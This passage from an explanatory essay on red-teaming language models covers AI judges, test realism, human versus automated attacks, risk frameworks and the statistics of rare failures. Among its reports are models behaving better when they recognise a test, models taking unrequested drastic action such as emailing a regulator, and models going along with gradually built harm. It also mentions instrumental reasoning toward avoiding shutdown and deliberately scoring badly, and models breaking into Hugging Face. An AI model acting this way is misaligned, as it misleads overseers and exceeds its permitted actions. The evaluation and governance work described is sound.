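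Samvelyan and colleagues checked their judges on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time. But a judge has many more chances to make a mistake in a long search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker that makes 500 independent attempts on a perfectly safe model has a 99% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.99^500).

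*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tested four AI judges on 6,642 human-labelled replies that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, and the four did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because the first judge had filtered out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. The judges were also specialised models from 2024, so the result may not hold for the best current models. But the errors changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

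Other studies found much better judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the judge and a human annotator reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on whether 185 replies were unsafe. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 replies and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 10 and missed 26, about 13% of the harmful replies. Most of the misses were subtle cases.

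The reliability of an AI judge also depends on the type of harm. Microsoft identified medicine and cybersecurity as weak spots, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) adds advice in regulated fields such as finance. An automated search may therefore find plenty of violent text but miss bad financial advice. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* still trusted human judgment more. A sensible compromise is to have people check the replies the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed, since the flagged replies alone can't show what it missed.

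### When the model recognises the test

A target that notices it is in a test may behave better than it would with real users. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite earlier work in which some models said they suspected a test in 17–21% of audits. Because a model can also be suspicious without saying so, the researchers showed each target a Petri transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the Petri transcript about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 picked it 1% of the time.

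To make the tests more realistic, researchers had the auditor draft four versions of each move and revise each one twice, using criticism from another copy of the target, which then chose the most realistic version. Across 149 seeds, the win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. In coding tests, running the target inside software that programmers use raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%. The tests were still easy to recognise with either method.

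The more realistic audits showed that an artificial test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, but mainly in blunt scenarios with documented wrongdoing and nobody else to contact. It did this less in the realistic versions. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the auditor announced a harmful aim, but in the realistic versions it often went along when the same harm built up gradually as part of routine work.

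Making tests more realistic has drawbacks. The auditor strayed further from its seed, especially with GPT-5.5. Using about the same computing power to run more attempts instead turned up more worrying behaviour, though in less realistic conversations. A copy of the target that helps design the test could also collude with the target, but Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this. Anthropic separately made Petri more realistic, which cut test recognition among Claude models by a median of 47%. But some targets then overlooked the temptations hidden in the scenario, which may explain part of their better behaviour.

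### People and machines compared

The largest direct comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in security puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least part of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were about five times faster when they succeeded.

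The users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack software are probably better at these puzzles anyway, so part of the gap may reflect skill. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. Every puzzle had a known solution, so this is a comparison of stress tests and provides little evidence about who would discover an unlisted harm.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more controlled comparison, in which an automated system found vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the rate of human experts with the same number of queries to one open-weight model. The system found 47 vulnerabilities, including 12 attack patterns that the researchers considered new, but all of them fell within six threat categories chosen beforehand.

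Comparing people and software at equal numbers of queries isn't necessarily fair. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people write prompts more slowly but not necessarily less effectively, and that participants in open contests range from experts to beginners. Software can look better against the average participant than it would against a good professional.

OpenAI's GPT-Red has the most impressive result so far. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, and it succeeded in substantially more of them than the human competitors had. Its attacks also helped train GPT-5.6, and it succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time in the same kind of test. But people had written the competition's scenarios and goals, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed.

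Perez and colleagues had already found that 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from automated methods. The software was better at finding innocent-looking questions that led to bad replies, and ordinary users are more likely to ask such questions. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) recommends using people to widen the range of issues and software to produce examples in large numbers.

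Developers who divide the work this way will still need skilled testers. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit people's chances to build that expertise. If software runs all the routine attacks, new testers will have fewer easy cases to learn from before they have to find what the software missed.

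## The case that findings must change the risk analysis

People who favour free exploration, fixed tests or automated search mostly disagree about how to find problems, while risk-management specialists care more about what a company does after finding one. They count a search as risk identification only if a new finding leads someone to revise the company's threat models and the thresholds and safeguards based on them.

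Most companies would do something about the widower. Marlow's makers could retrain the assistant to suggest that he call his daughter, which would be a good fix. But unless someone also recorded that an assistant with a memory can draw lonely people away from their families, the company's account of how Marlow causes harm would stay the same. Next year the engineers might double the size of Marlow's memory, and the staff who approve the change would check it only for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

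A company can meet this standard even if its search finds nothing, and a finding needn't always change an estimate. The company might look into a report, decide that an existing threat model already covers it, and record why. The specialists object to a process in which no finding could have changed the analysis.

### How a finding upsets a threshold

Campos and colleagues propose paired thresholds, one for a model's abilities and one for its protections. Both are based on a risk tolerance, the most harm that a company (or, ideally, a regulator) will accept. In one fictional example, once a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the company must protect it to a set security level that keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

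A company that has fixed any two of the test score, the level of protection and the tolerated risk can derive the third from its threat model. Suppose testers notice that the model can direct a team of cheaper models, an ability that Cybench doesn't measure. A thief who stole a model scoring 60% could then do more damage than the company had assumed, and the old security level would not keep the risk below the tolerated 1%. The company could strengthen its protection, apply it at a lower score, or openly accept more risk. If it only blocks the conversation in which the testers found the ability, its policy will still understate the risk at that score and security level.

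Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to update their threat models and both kinds of threshold when red teaming during training produces a significant finding. Reviewers would sort findings in stages and analyze those that turn out to be serious more thoroughly. An early stage might use a fishbone diagram, a chart that groups the possible causes of a problem. For the widower, the branches might include Marlow's memory, its tendency to agree and the hours he spends with it.

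A reviewer who sorts findings by severity could still overlook his case, because one man not calling his daughter looks minor beside a cyberattack. The reviewer would have to ask how many of Marlow's users are in his position.

Staff close to a release date also have a reason to describe a serious finding as needing only a quick fix. Campos and colleagues warn that when each level of management has incentives to report good news, senior managers may hear only a small fraction of what they need to know. They recommend a chief risk officer who challenges decisions about risk but doesn't make them. They also want developers to promise not to interfere with or suppress outside testers' findings.

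### SaferAI's criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI turned this framework into 65 criteria for judging companies' published safety frameworks. Three of them set out what a company should commit to if it wants its open-ended red teaming to count:

- **A search inside the company.** Before releasing a frontier model, the company runs a process dedicated to finding unknown risks. It states what expertise the team needs and why its members have it, and explains why their time, resources and access to the model are adequate.
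- **A search by outsiders.** The company makes the same commitment, with the same details, for third parties.
- **A rule for using the findings.** A new risk, or a new pathway to a known one, triggers further threat modelling, which may mean updating several threat models or all of them.

The details in the first two criteria matter because "we conduct red teaming" could describe two interns with an afternoon to spare.

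SaferAI illustrates the rule with instrumental reasoning, in which a model works out that an intermediate aim, such as getting more computing power or avoiding shutdown, would help it reach its goal. Evidence of this would probably require a company to update several threat models, not just the obvious one for loss of control. A threat model for cyberattack may rest on the assumption that a person directs each step, which is less safe if the model pursues its own aims. A threat model for biological weapons may depend on test scores, and a model that reasons instrumentally could have reason to score badly.

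The rule for using the findings has surprisingly little weight in SaferAI's own scoring. It makes up 0.6% of a company's overall score (25% × 40% × 40% × 15%), while the two criteria on searching make up 5%. A similar rule for risks discovered after release adds about another 0.6%. A company could therefore ignore the central demand of this approach and lose almost none of its score. None of the twelve companies SaferAI assessed came close to meeting that demand.

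Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark taken from other industries. Their paper shares authors with the framework by Campos and colleagues, so the two documents amount to one argument. Because the criteria cover only what companies have written down, a firm that diligently revises its threat models but hasn't committed to this in writing would score badly. There is some reason to want a written commitment, though, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a developer can't be fined on that basis for breaking a commitment the framework doesn't contain.

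### What the EU code requires

The European Union has put much of this approach into its Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced general-purpose models and covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from those models' capabilities. Developers who sign agree to identify these risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they must add safeguards and repeat the process.

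Identification comes under Measure 2.1. The developer compiles a list of possible risks, drawing on relevant information about the model and similar models, including incidents, near misses and what monitoring has picked up since release. It then works out which of them are systemic. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
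- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For other risks, the European Commission gives a much wider set of examples that developers must draw on. They include child sexual abuse material, radicalising content and public mental health, where the widower's case might fit. Fraud isn't named, though it could come under economic security or illegal content.

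A harm listed among the examples may still go untested, because a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A developer could argue that much weaker models can already produce abusive or radicalising text, so the risk isn't specific to its new model. The developer would then have considered the harm, as the code requires, and would have no duty under this chapter to analyse it further.

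The developer then analyses each risk it has identified. Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that include open-ended testing, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Under Measure 3.3, the developer must take the results into account when modelling how the risk could lead to harm. It estimates the risk's probability and severity under Measure 3.4. Under Measure 4.1, it compares the risk with criteria set in advance, adding a safety margin for uncertainty. For a new route to a known harm, this process is close to what Campos and colleagues ask for. If testers exploring cyberattack discover that a model can direct a team of cheaper ones, the developer has a clear way to include the finding in the threat model and then use it in the decision on release.

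### What happens to a wholly new risk

The code mentions open-ended testing only in its part on analysing risks that the developer has already identified. The stated purpose of the testing is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk" under analysis. Read literally, this requires the developer to explore each risk on its list but not to look for risks outside that list. The two weeks in which Marlow's testers chose what to try would go beyond what the code requires.

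Ziosi and colleagues treat the steps of risk management as conceptual distinctions and expect techniques to overlap between them. On that reading, where a sentence appears in the code shouldn't matter much. A sensible developer that found an unlisted risk while testing for manipulation would add it to the list.

The European Commission's code leaves several ways for findings to change the risk analysis, but each has a limit. Measure 2.1 covers "relevant information about the model", which must include a surprising test result, but the developer normally compiles its list of risks before the main testing begins. The code also allows developers to repeat the elements of risk analysis "recursively", but only for a risk they have already identified. Measure 4.2 calls for another round of risk identification, but only when the developer has found the existing risks unacceptable or expects to soon.

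Measure 7.6 is probably the most useful. Each developer must write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, it must update the report and repeat the whole process, including risk identification. Discovering a serious risk that the report missed ought to count as such grounds. But the developer decides whether the grounds are reasonable, and by the time the report exists, the model is usually on sale or about to be.

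A new risk can therefore enter the analysis, but mainly because somebody chooses to add it. SaferAI's criteria are clearer because they require both a search for unknown risks and a response to the findings.

### METR's two drafts

Two sample policies show how easily this step can be overlooked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote them for an imaginary developer. The earlier one, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, follows the third draft of the EU code. In its section on exploratory research and open-ended red teaming, the developer promises to involve civil society, academics, security researchers and affected communities, and to give them freedom to explore.

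That section ends with a five-point list called "Integration of findings". It commits the developer to analysing what the results mean for systemic risk, incorporating them into its risk assessments, using them to improve later evaluations, sharing them with authorities where appropriate, and applying them to its safeguards. These steps cover most of what risk-management specialists want. But the list doesn't mention revising thresholds, and it doesn't name anyone responsible or set a deadline, so a company that adopted the wording could be slow about all five points without breaking its promise.

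METR rewrote the document after the Commission published the final code. In the new *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 13 August, the summary still commits the hypothetical developer to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, but the contents no longer list a section on exploration or on integrating findings. The developer does promise a full reassessment when a model's capabilities or the assumptions behind its risk decision change materially. A good reviewer could use that clause to reopen the analysis after a surprising finding, but a tester would find it harder to tell from the policy what should happen to her report.

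METR probably made the change to fit the final code, not because it had reconsidered, since each draft was meant to fit the version of the code current at the time. Both drafts are templates that METR doesn't present as its ideal, and they aren't evidence of what any company does.

### Can the EU enforce it?

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. CSET explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. In July 2025, Meta said it wouldn't sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

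The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

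In principle, the AI Office can check whether a finding changed a developer's risk analysis. A developer that follows the code must send the Office the relevant test results, a description of how it identified and modelled its risks, and a log of how and why it has updated its report. An official could read that a tester found a new route to harm in March and see whether the developer changed its threat model in April.

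This takes people, and the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. The office also depends on what companies tell it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business report.

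CSET points out that developers need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The public will therefore rarely be able to see how a finding affected a decision.

### A fraud finding, worked through

An invented case illustrates the whole chain. A developer much larger than Marlow's has a chat assistant that criminals use for romance scams. The developer's threat model estimates the added losses by multiplying the number of extra approaches to victims that the assistant makes possible each month, the share that succeed, and the average loss. The company assumes 10,000 approaches, a 1% success rate and a loss of $2,000, which comes to $200,000 a month. That is below its limit of $500,000, so it plans to release the new version.

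A novelist working as an open-ended tester asks the assistant to write letters from a dozen characters and notices that it keeps all their histories straight for weeks. Nothing in her conversation violates any policy, and she reports it mainly because it surprised her. A reviewer who knows the fraud threat model remembers its assumption that scammers lose track of what they have told each victim, which limits how many victims one person can handle and exposes some of the lies. The reviewer raises the estimates to 20,000 approaches and a success rate of 1.5%.

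| | Before the finding | After the finding | With a new safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra approaches a month | 10,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Victims a month | 100 | 300 | 180 |
| Monthly loss at $2,000 each | $200,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 |

The new estimate of $600,000 is over the limit, so the company can't release the model as planned. Neither change alone would have put the estimate over the limit, since doubling the approaches gives $400,000 and raising the success rate gives $300,000. A reviewer who noticed only one effect would have updated the threat model, found the estimate within the limit and approved the release.

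The company now needs a safeguard that prevents at least a sixth of the loss. It develops monitoring for the same invented person writing from many accounts, and estimates that this would stop 40% of the approaches and reduce the loss to $360,000. It also starts measuring how many characters each new model can keep consistent over a month, and makes the monitoring compulsory for models above a set level. The risk register records the loss before and after the safeguard, and names the person who must check that the monitoring actually stops 40% of the approaches.

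If the company had looked only for violations, it would have set the novelist's report aside and released the model with an estimate of $200,000.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Nobody in this example knows that the success rate is 1.5%. If the reviewer had written 1.2%, the loss would have been $480,000 and the release could have gone ahead. The decision depends on a difference of 0.3 percentage points that no one has measured, and a manager who wants to release on time has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Real companies have the same problem. METR warns in both of its drafts that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm.

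The usual reply is that a company can't avoid guessing. If it releases the model without a calculation, it has still decided that the losses are acceptable, but nobody can see what it assumed. Campos and colleagues make this point about risk tolerance. They think developers currently set it through their choice of safeguards, so most outsiders can't tell what it is. If the company writes down its guess of 1.2%, a colleague or an auditor can at least dispute it.

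A rough calculation can also show which guess matters most. With 20,000 approaches, the company passes its limit at a success rate of 1.25%, so it only needs good evidence on whether the rate is above or below that point. It could ask fraud investigators for an estimate. If they put the rate between 0.8% and 2%, the loss is between $320,000 and $800,000, and a company that takes its safety margin seriously would have to treat the limit as passed.

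For harder questions, Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The results are still opinions, but several experts have to defend them. The experts might judge, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points.

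Risk can also be estimated in words, and the European Commission accepts terms such as "moderate" or "critical". These avoid false precision, but a finding can more easily leave the estimate unchanged. The fraud risk might have been rated "moderate" at both $200,000 and $600,000, in which case the novelist's discovery would not have changed the recorded risk.

The strength of the objection depends on the harm. Fraud is common, so the company can compare its estimate with reported losses a year later and correct it. Biological attacks are so rare that even experts' most careful estimate of their likelihood may remain a guess. In that case, learning that one step is easier than the company thought may be a better reason to strengthen a safeguard than any new estimate of the total risk.

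## The case that red teaming proves little

The fraud calculation depended on estimates, and sceptics doubt that red teaming can supply them. They argue that exercises vary so much, and developers disclose so little, that an outsider learns almost nothing from hearing that experts red-teamed a model. Even with full disclosure, a few thousand conversations without a failure would be weak evidence about the millions that take place after release.

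### What outsiders can learn from published exercises

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises found through public reports and news stories, and surveyed 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at a public event in 2023.

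The exercises had little in common. Anthropic's work on Claude 2 focused on national security, while others had only the broad aim of finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Most testers used an API, though some experts also had access to versions without safeguards.

What an attacker could do varied from paper to paper. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, while in others the attacker could tamper with the training data or had enough computing power to search for strings of text that defeat a model's refusals. A model that withstands typed prompts might still fail against the other attacks.

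Feffer and colleagues also complain that 69 of the papers studied only risks on which people disagree, such as hate speech, while 19 studied only risks that everyone agrees are unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. Their division is debatable. They put bomb-making instructions in the disputed group, arguing that some people would accept such answers in some contexts.

Disclosure was patchy. Only three of the six cases came with published examples of harmful behaviour, and only Anthropic's crowdworker study came with the full set of attacks. None gave the full cost, so outside groups couldn't tell what a similar exercise would take. Developers often left out how they dealt with the problems, and their response to academics who reported flaws was mostly muted. In one exception, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data and OpenAI made this harder to do, but only after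 the researchers published their paper, 90 days after telling the company.

No developer in the six cases decided against releasing its model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may stop an in-house team from recommending that a model be withheld, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to enforce it. However, a company that quietly dropped a model after bad results would probably not have published a report for them to find.

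"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concludes that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a term for visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them much. The paper does not dismiss the testing itself, which in all six cases it examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

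Their cases are also old now. Anthropic's 2026 cards are much more detailed, but they still include no pass mark for the multi-turn tests, so part of the complaint applies to them too.

### Who runs the exercises and who is missing

For *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, researchers from the institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance interviewed 26 practitioners and participants, mostly in 2023, and observed three public events. The alliance had been a partner in one of the largest public events, so the researchers weren't entirely detached.

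Developers that hire outside testers usually require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Testers often chose not to tell the company about a safety problem because they feared that, once they had, the agreement would stop them from speaking or writing about it later. A list of findings may therefore be short partly because testers withheld some. One interviewee wanted governments and foundations to pay testers instead, which would at least remove the financial conflict of interest.

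Companies rarely told these testers what they had done with the findings. One practitioner said that her team red-teamed only major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow the work. A customer may therefore be using a version that nobody red-teamed.

The interviewees disagreed about who was missing from the exercises. Some wanted more people with local or personal knowledge. A community college student asked a model about a small home town in India and got only a general answer. A tester who had never heard of the town would have had trouble judging it. An expert in AI governance complained instead that companies recruited people with no training in testing and then treated their results as valid. Both complaints are reasonable, since noticing a wrong answer about a town and breaking a security filter take different knowledge.

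In either case, red teaming covers ordinary use poorly. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner said. The researchers also object that the public usually tests only finished systems and has little say in what companies build.

### What came of DEF CON 2023

The best-known attempt to bring in the public took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, an account from the White House science office, called it the first event of its kind. According to the organisers' figures in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages over two and a half days, in 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The organisers tried to widen participation, and 220 participants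 were community college students.

Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many as possible of 21 set challenges, such as getting a model to invent a place or make an arithmetic mistake. On average, people held about eight conversations of roughly six minutes each, which was too little time for anyone to have found the problem with Marlow and the widower.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that 76% of the submitted attempts to elicit faulty maths succeeded, as did 61% of those for geographic misinformation and 45% of those for legal misinformation. Getting the models to break their own rules was much harder. Because people chose which attempts to submit and had little reason to submit failed ones, these percentages don't measure the models' error rates.

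OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' 2024 report. The organisers found that role play and speaking with authority about a subject both worked well. They warned that innocent users can do something similar by accident when they tell a chatbot about their preferences and circumstances, and it gives them the answer they want to hear. This is close to what happened to the widower, so even a hurried public event produced an insight about ordinary use.

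The event was much less useful for holding any company to account. The published data don't show which developer's model produced each reply. The eight systems also weren't comparable, because some were research models with little safety training and others were products with extra layers of protection. A business couldn't use the results to choose between two developers, and nobody could check a year later whether a particular model had improved.

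TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) reported plans to present the challenge's results to the United Nations. The organisers released the conversations to researchers, and in 2024 the data became the basis of a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. The summary of the report doesn't mention any developer changing its model.

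### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose Marlow's makers check 3,000 of its conversations, drawn at random, and find no failures. If a share p of all conversations fail, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If Marlow goes on to have 10 million conversations, the clean result is still consistent with 10,000 failures. To lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million, the company would need 3 million clean conversations.

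Red teamers, however, deliberately try to make the model fail instead of sampling conversations at random, so finding no failures can be much stronger evidence of safety than the formula suggests. Suppose all 3,000 conversations were fraud attempts by testers as skilled as real criminals, and that one in 10,000 real conversations is such an attempt. Ten million real conversations would then include 1,000 fraud attempts and, with a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the model would fail in at most about one of them.

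But the same 3,000 conversations would provide no evidence about lonely widowers, because none of them involved one. Testers can hold any number of conversations and still have no evidence about a subject they neglect, as Anthropic's crowdworkers neglected requests for advice.

The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if testers generate them from a dozen scenarios. Real attackers keep adapting after the test ends, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better.

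When testers do find failures, the rate they measure is usually higher than the rate in ordinary use. A team that breaks Marlow in 20% of its conversations has probably shown that a determined attacker can succeed, but the rate among ordinary users could be a thousand times lower. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* makes the same point about collections of red-team conversations, which can help developers improve a model but don't measure how often it fails in normal use.

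### Estimating the types of failure still unseen

A developer would also like to know how many types of failure its testers have missed. Part of the answer comes from wartime codebreaking. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, Alan Turing developed the method now called the Good-Turing estimate while working on the Enigma codes. In its simplest form:

chance that the next finding is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ total findings

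Suppose Marlow's testers report 200 findings, and reviewers sort them by type. Thirty types have only one finding each. The chance that the next finding will be of a new type is then about 30/200, or 15%.

This is because 30 of the 200 findings are of a type that doesn't appear among the other 199. If one finding were picked at random and set aside, there would be a 15% chance that its type was missing from the rest. The next finding has roughly the same chance of being a new type.

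*STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. For 200 findings, the typical error is therefore at most about seven percentage points (√(1/200) ≈ 0.07), so the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%. The estimate is still good enough to distinguish a search that has nearly stopped producing new findings from one that has barely started.

*STADS* applies the estimate to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It treats testing like a wildlife survey, in which each input is a specimen that may belong to one or more species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the method is useful even if a fuzzer has found no errors. The first input to expose an error would have to belong to a new species, so the chance of finding an error can't be higher than the chance of finding a new species. Testers can also project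 how far the chance of finding a new species would fall with more inputs. Marlow's makers could use such a projection to decide whether to pay for another fortnight of testing.

Chatbot testing fits these assumptions less well. The method assumes that findings keep coming from the same source in the same way. A fuzzer can meet that condition fairly easily, but people get bored, copy a trick that worked or follow a colleague's idea. If one of Marlow's testers used a template to add 200 near-copies of a known failure, the estimate would drop from 15% to 7.5% (30/400), even though nobody had explored anything new. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used templates this way.

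The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a type. If they file the widower's case under "bad advice" with a dozen others, it is no longer a type seen once. With fine enough categories, nearly every finding becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A company could therefore get a reassuringly low estimate by using broad categories.

Even a sound estimate of 15% is only the chance that the next finding by the same kind of team will be a new type of problem. It doesn't mean that 15% of Marlow's problems are still undiscovered, and it doesn't indicate how serious the undiscovered ones are. A grief counsellor who joined the team might find new types much faster.

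### Forecasting rare failures

Anthropic has tried to get more information out of a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model doesn't always answer the same question the same way, so a question it refuses 999 times might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the probability that each question gets a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording a single pass or fail.

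Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and these rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. An invented example shows the pattern. Suppose that the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and that the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase:

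| Number of questions | Chance for the worst question | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer that had tested 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, though, somebody will probably find a question that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest values, using a result from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate rare floods.

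They tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safeguards wrote 100,000 questions about each one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the question-set sizes they tried. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

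A factor of ten is a wide margin, though impressive for an event that nobody has seen. The decision in the fraud example depended on whether a success rate was above or below 1.25%, and a forecast this rough couldn't have settled it. Most of the tests measured how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

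Jones and colleagues also found that total risk could be high even when no single question was very dangerous, because many tiny chances add up.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a related method by splitting 7,725 questions into 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent later use. The method reliably forecast the risk in the larger set from the smaller one, but this was an easier task because the larger set was only a little over twice the size.

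Both studies assume that later questions resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say they didn't test what happens when attackers adapt or people start using a model for something new. Someone also has to name a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability. The method could help Marlow's makers estimate how often it will write a fake bank letter, but it would not have helped them discover the widower's case.

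### What defenders reply

Defenders of red teaming accept much of the statistical argument but answer that it applies only to tests that find no problems. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* compared red teaming to an antigen test for COVID-19, where a positive result is probably right but a negative one leaves you unsure. The security researcher James Anderson made the same point in 1972, when he wrote that unsuccessful attacks by tiger teams, an early form of red team, "provide no basis for asserting that a system is secure". He added that no tiger team that he knew of had failed.

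One transcript is enough to prove that Marlow can encourage a lonely man to avoid his daughter. Its makers should check that the transcript is genuine and try to reproduce the problem, but they don't need a random sample to know that it exists. If the company had publicly said that Marlow never does this, the transcript would show that this was false.

CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants in the 2024 event had to find flaws that the model card, a published description of the model and its limits, had not captured. They were checking the model against its developer's own account, so a finding has a clearer meaning than a high score in a contest. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* welcomed the event's emphasis on process and rigour.

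Practitioners also object that they don't make the claim critics are attacking. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, and the practitioner who made the antigen comparison said that nobody uses a red team to prove a system safe, which he said requires a separate measurement stage. This is a good defense of careful practitioners, but it doesn't help a customer who reads only that experts red-teamed the product and naturally takes this as a sign of safety.

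Better disclosure would help that customer. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, and propose that every report cover at least four things:

- the time, money and other resources the exercise used
- whether it met goals set beforehand
- what the developer did about the findings
- what other tests the model went through

They also want reports to name any significant risks that the team knowingly left untested. This might be the most useful addition, because it would stop readers from assuming that the team tested for an unmentioned harm and found no problem.

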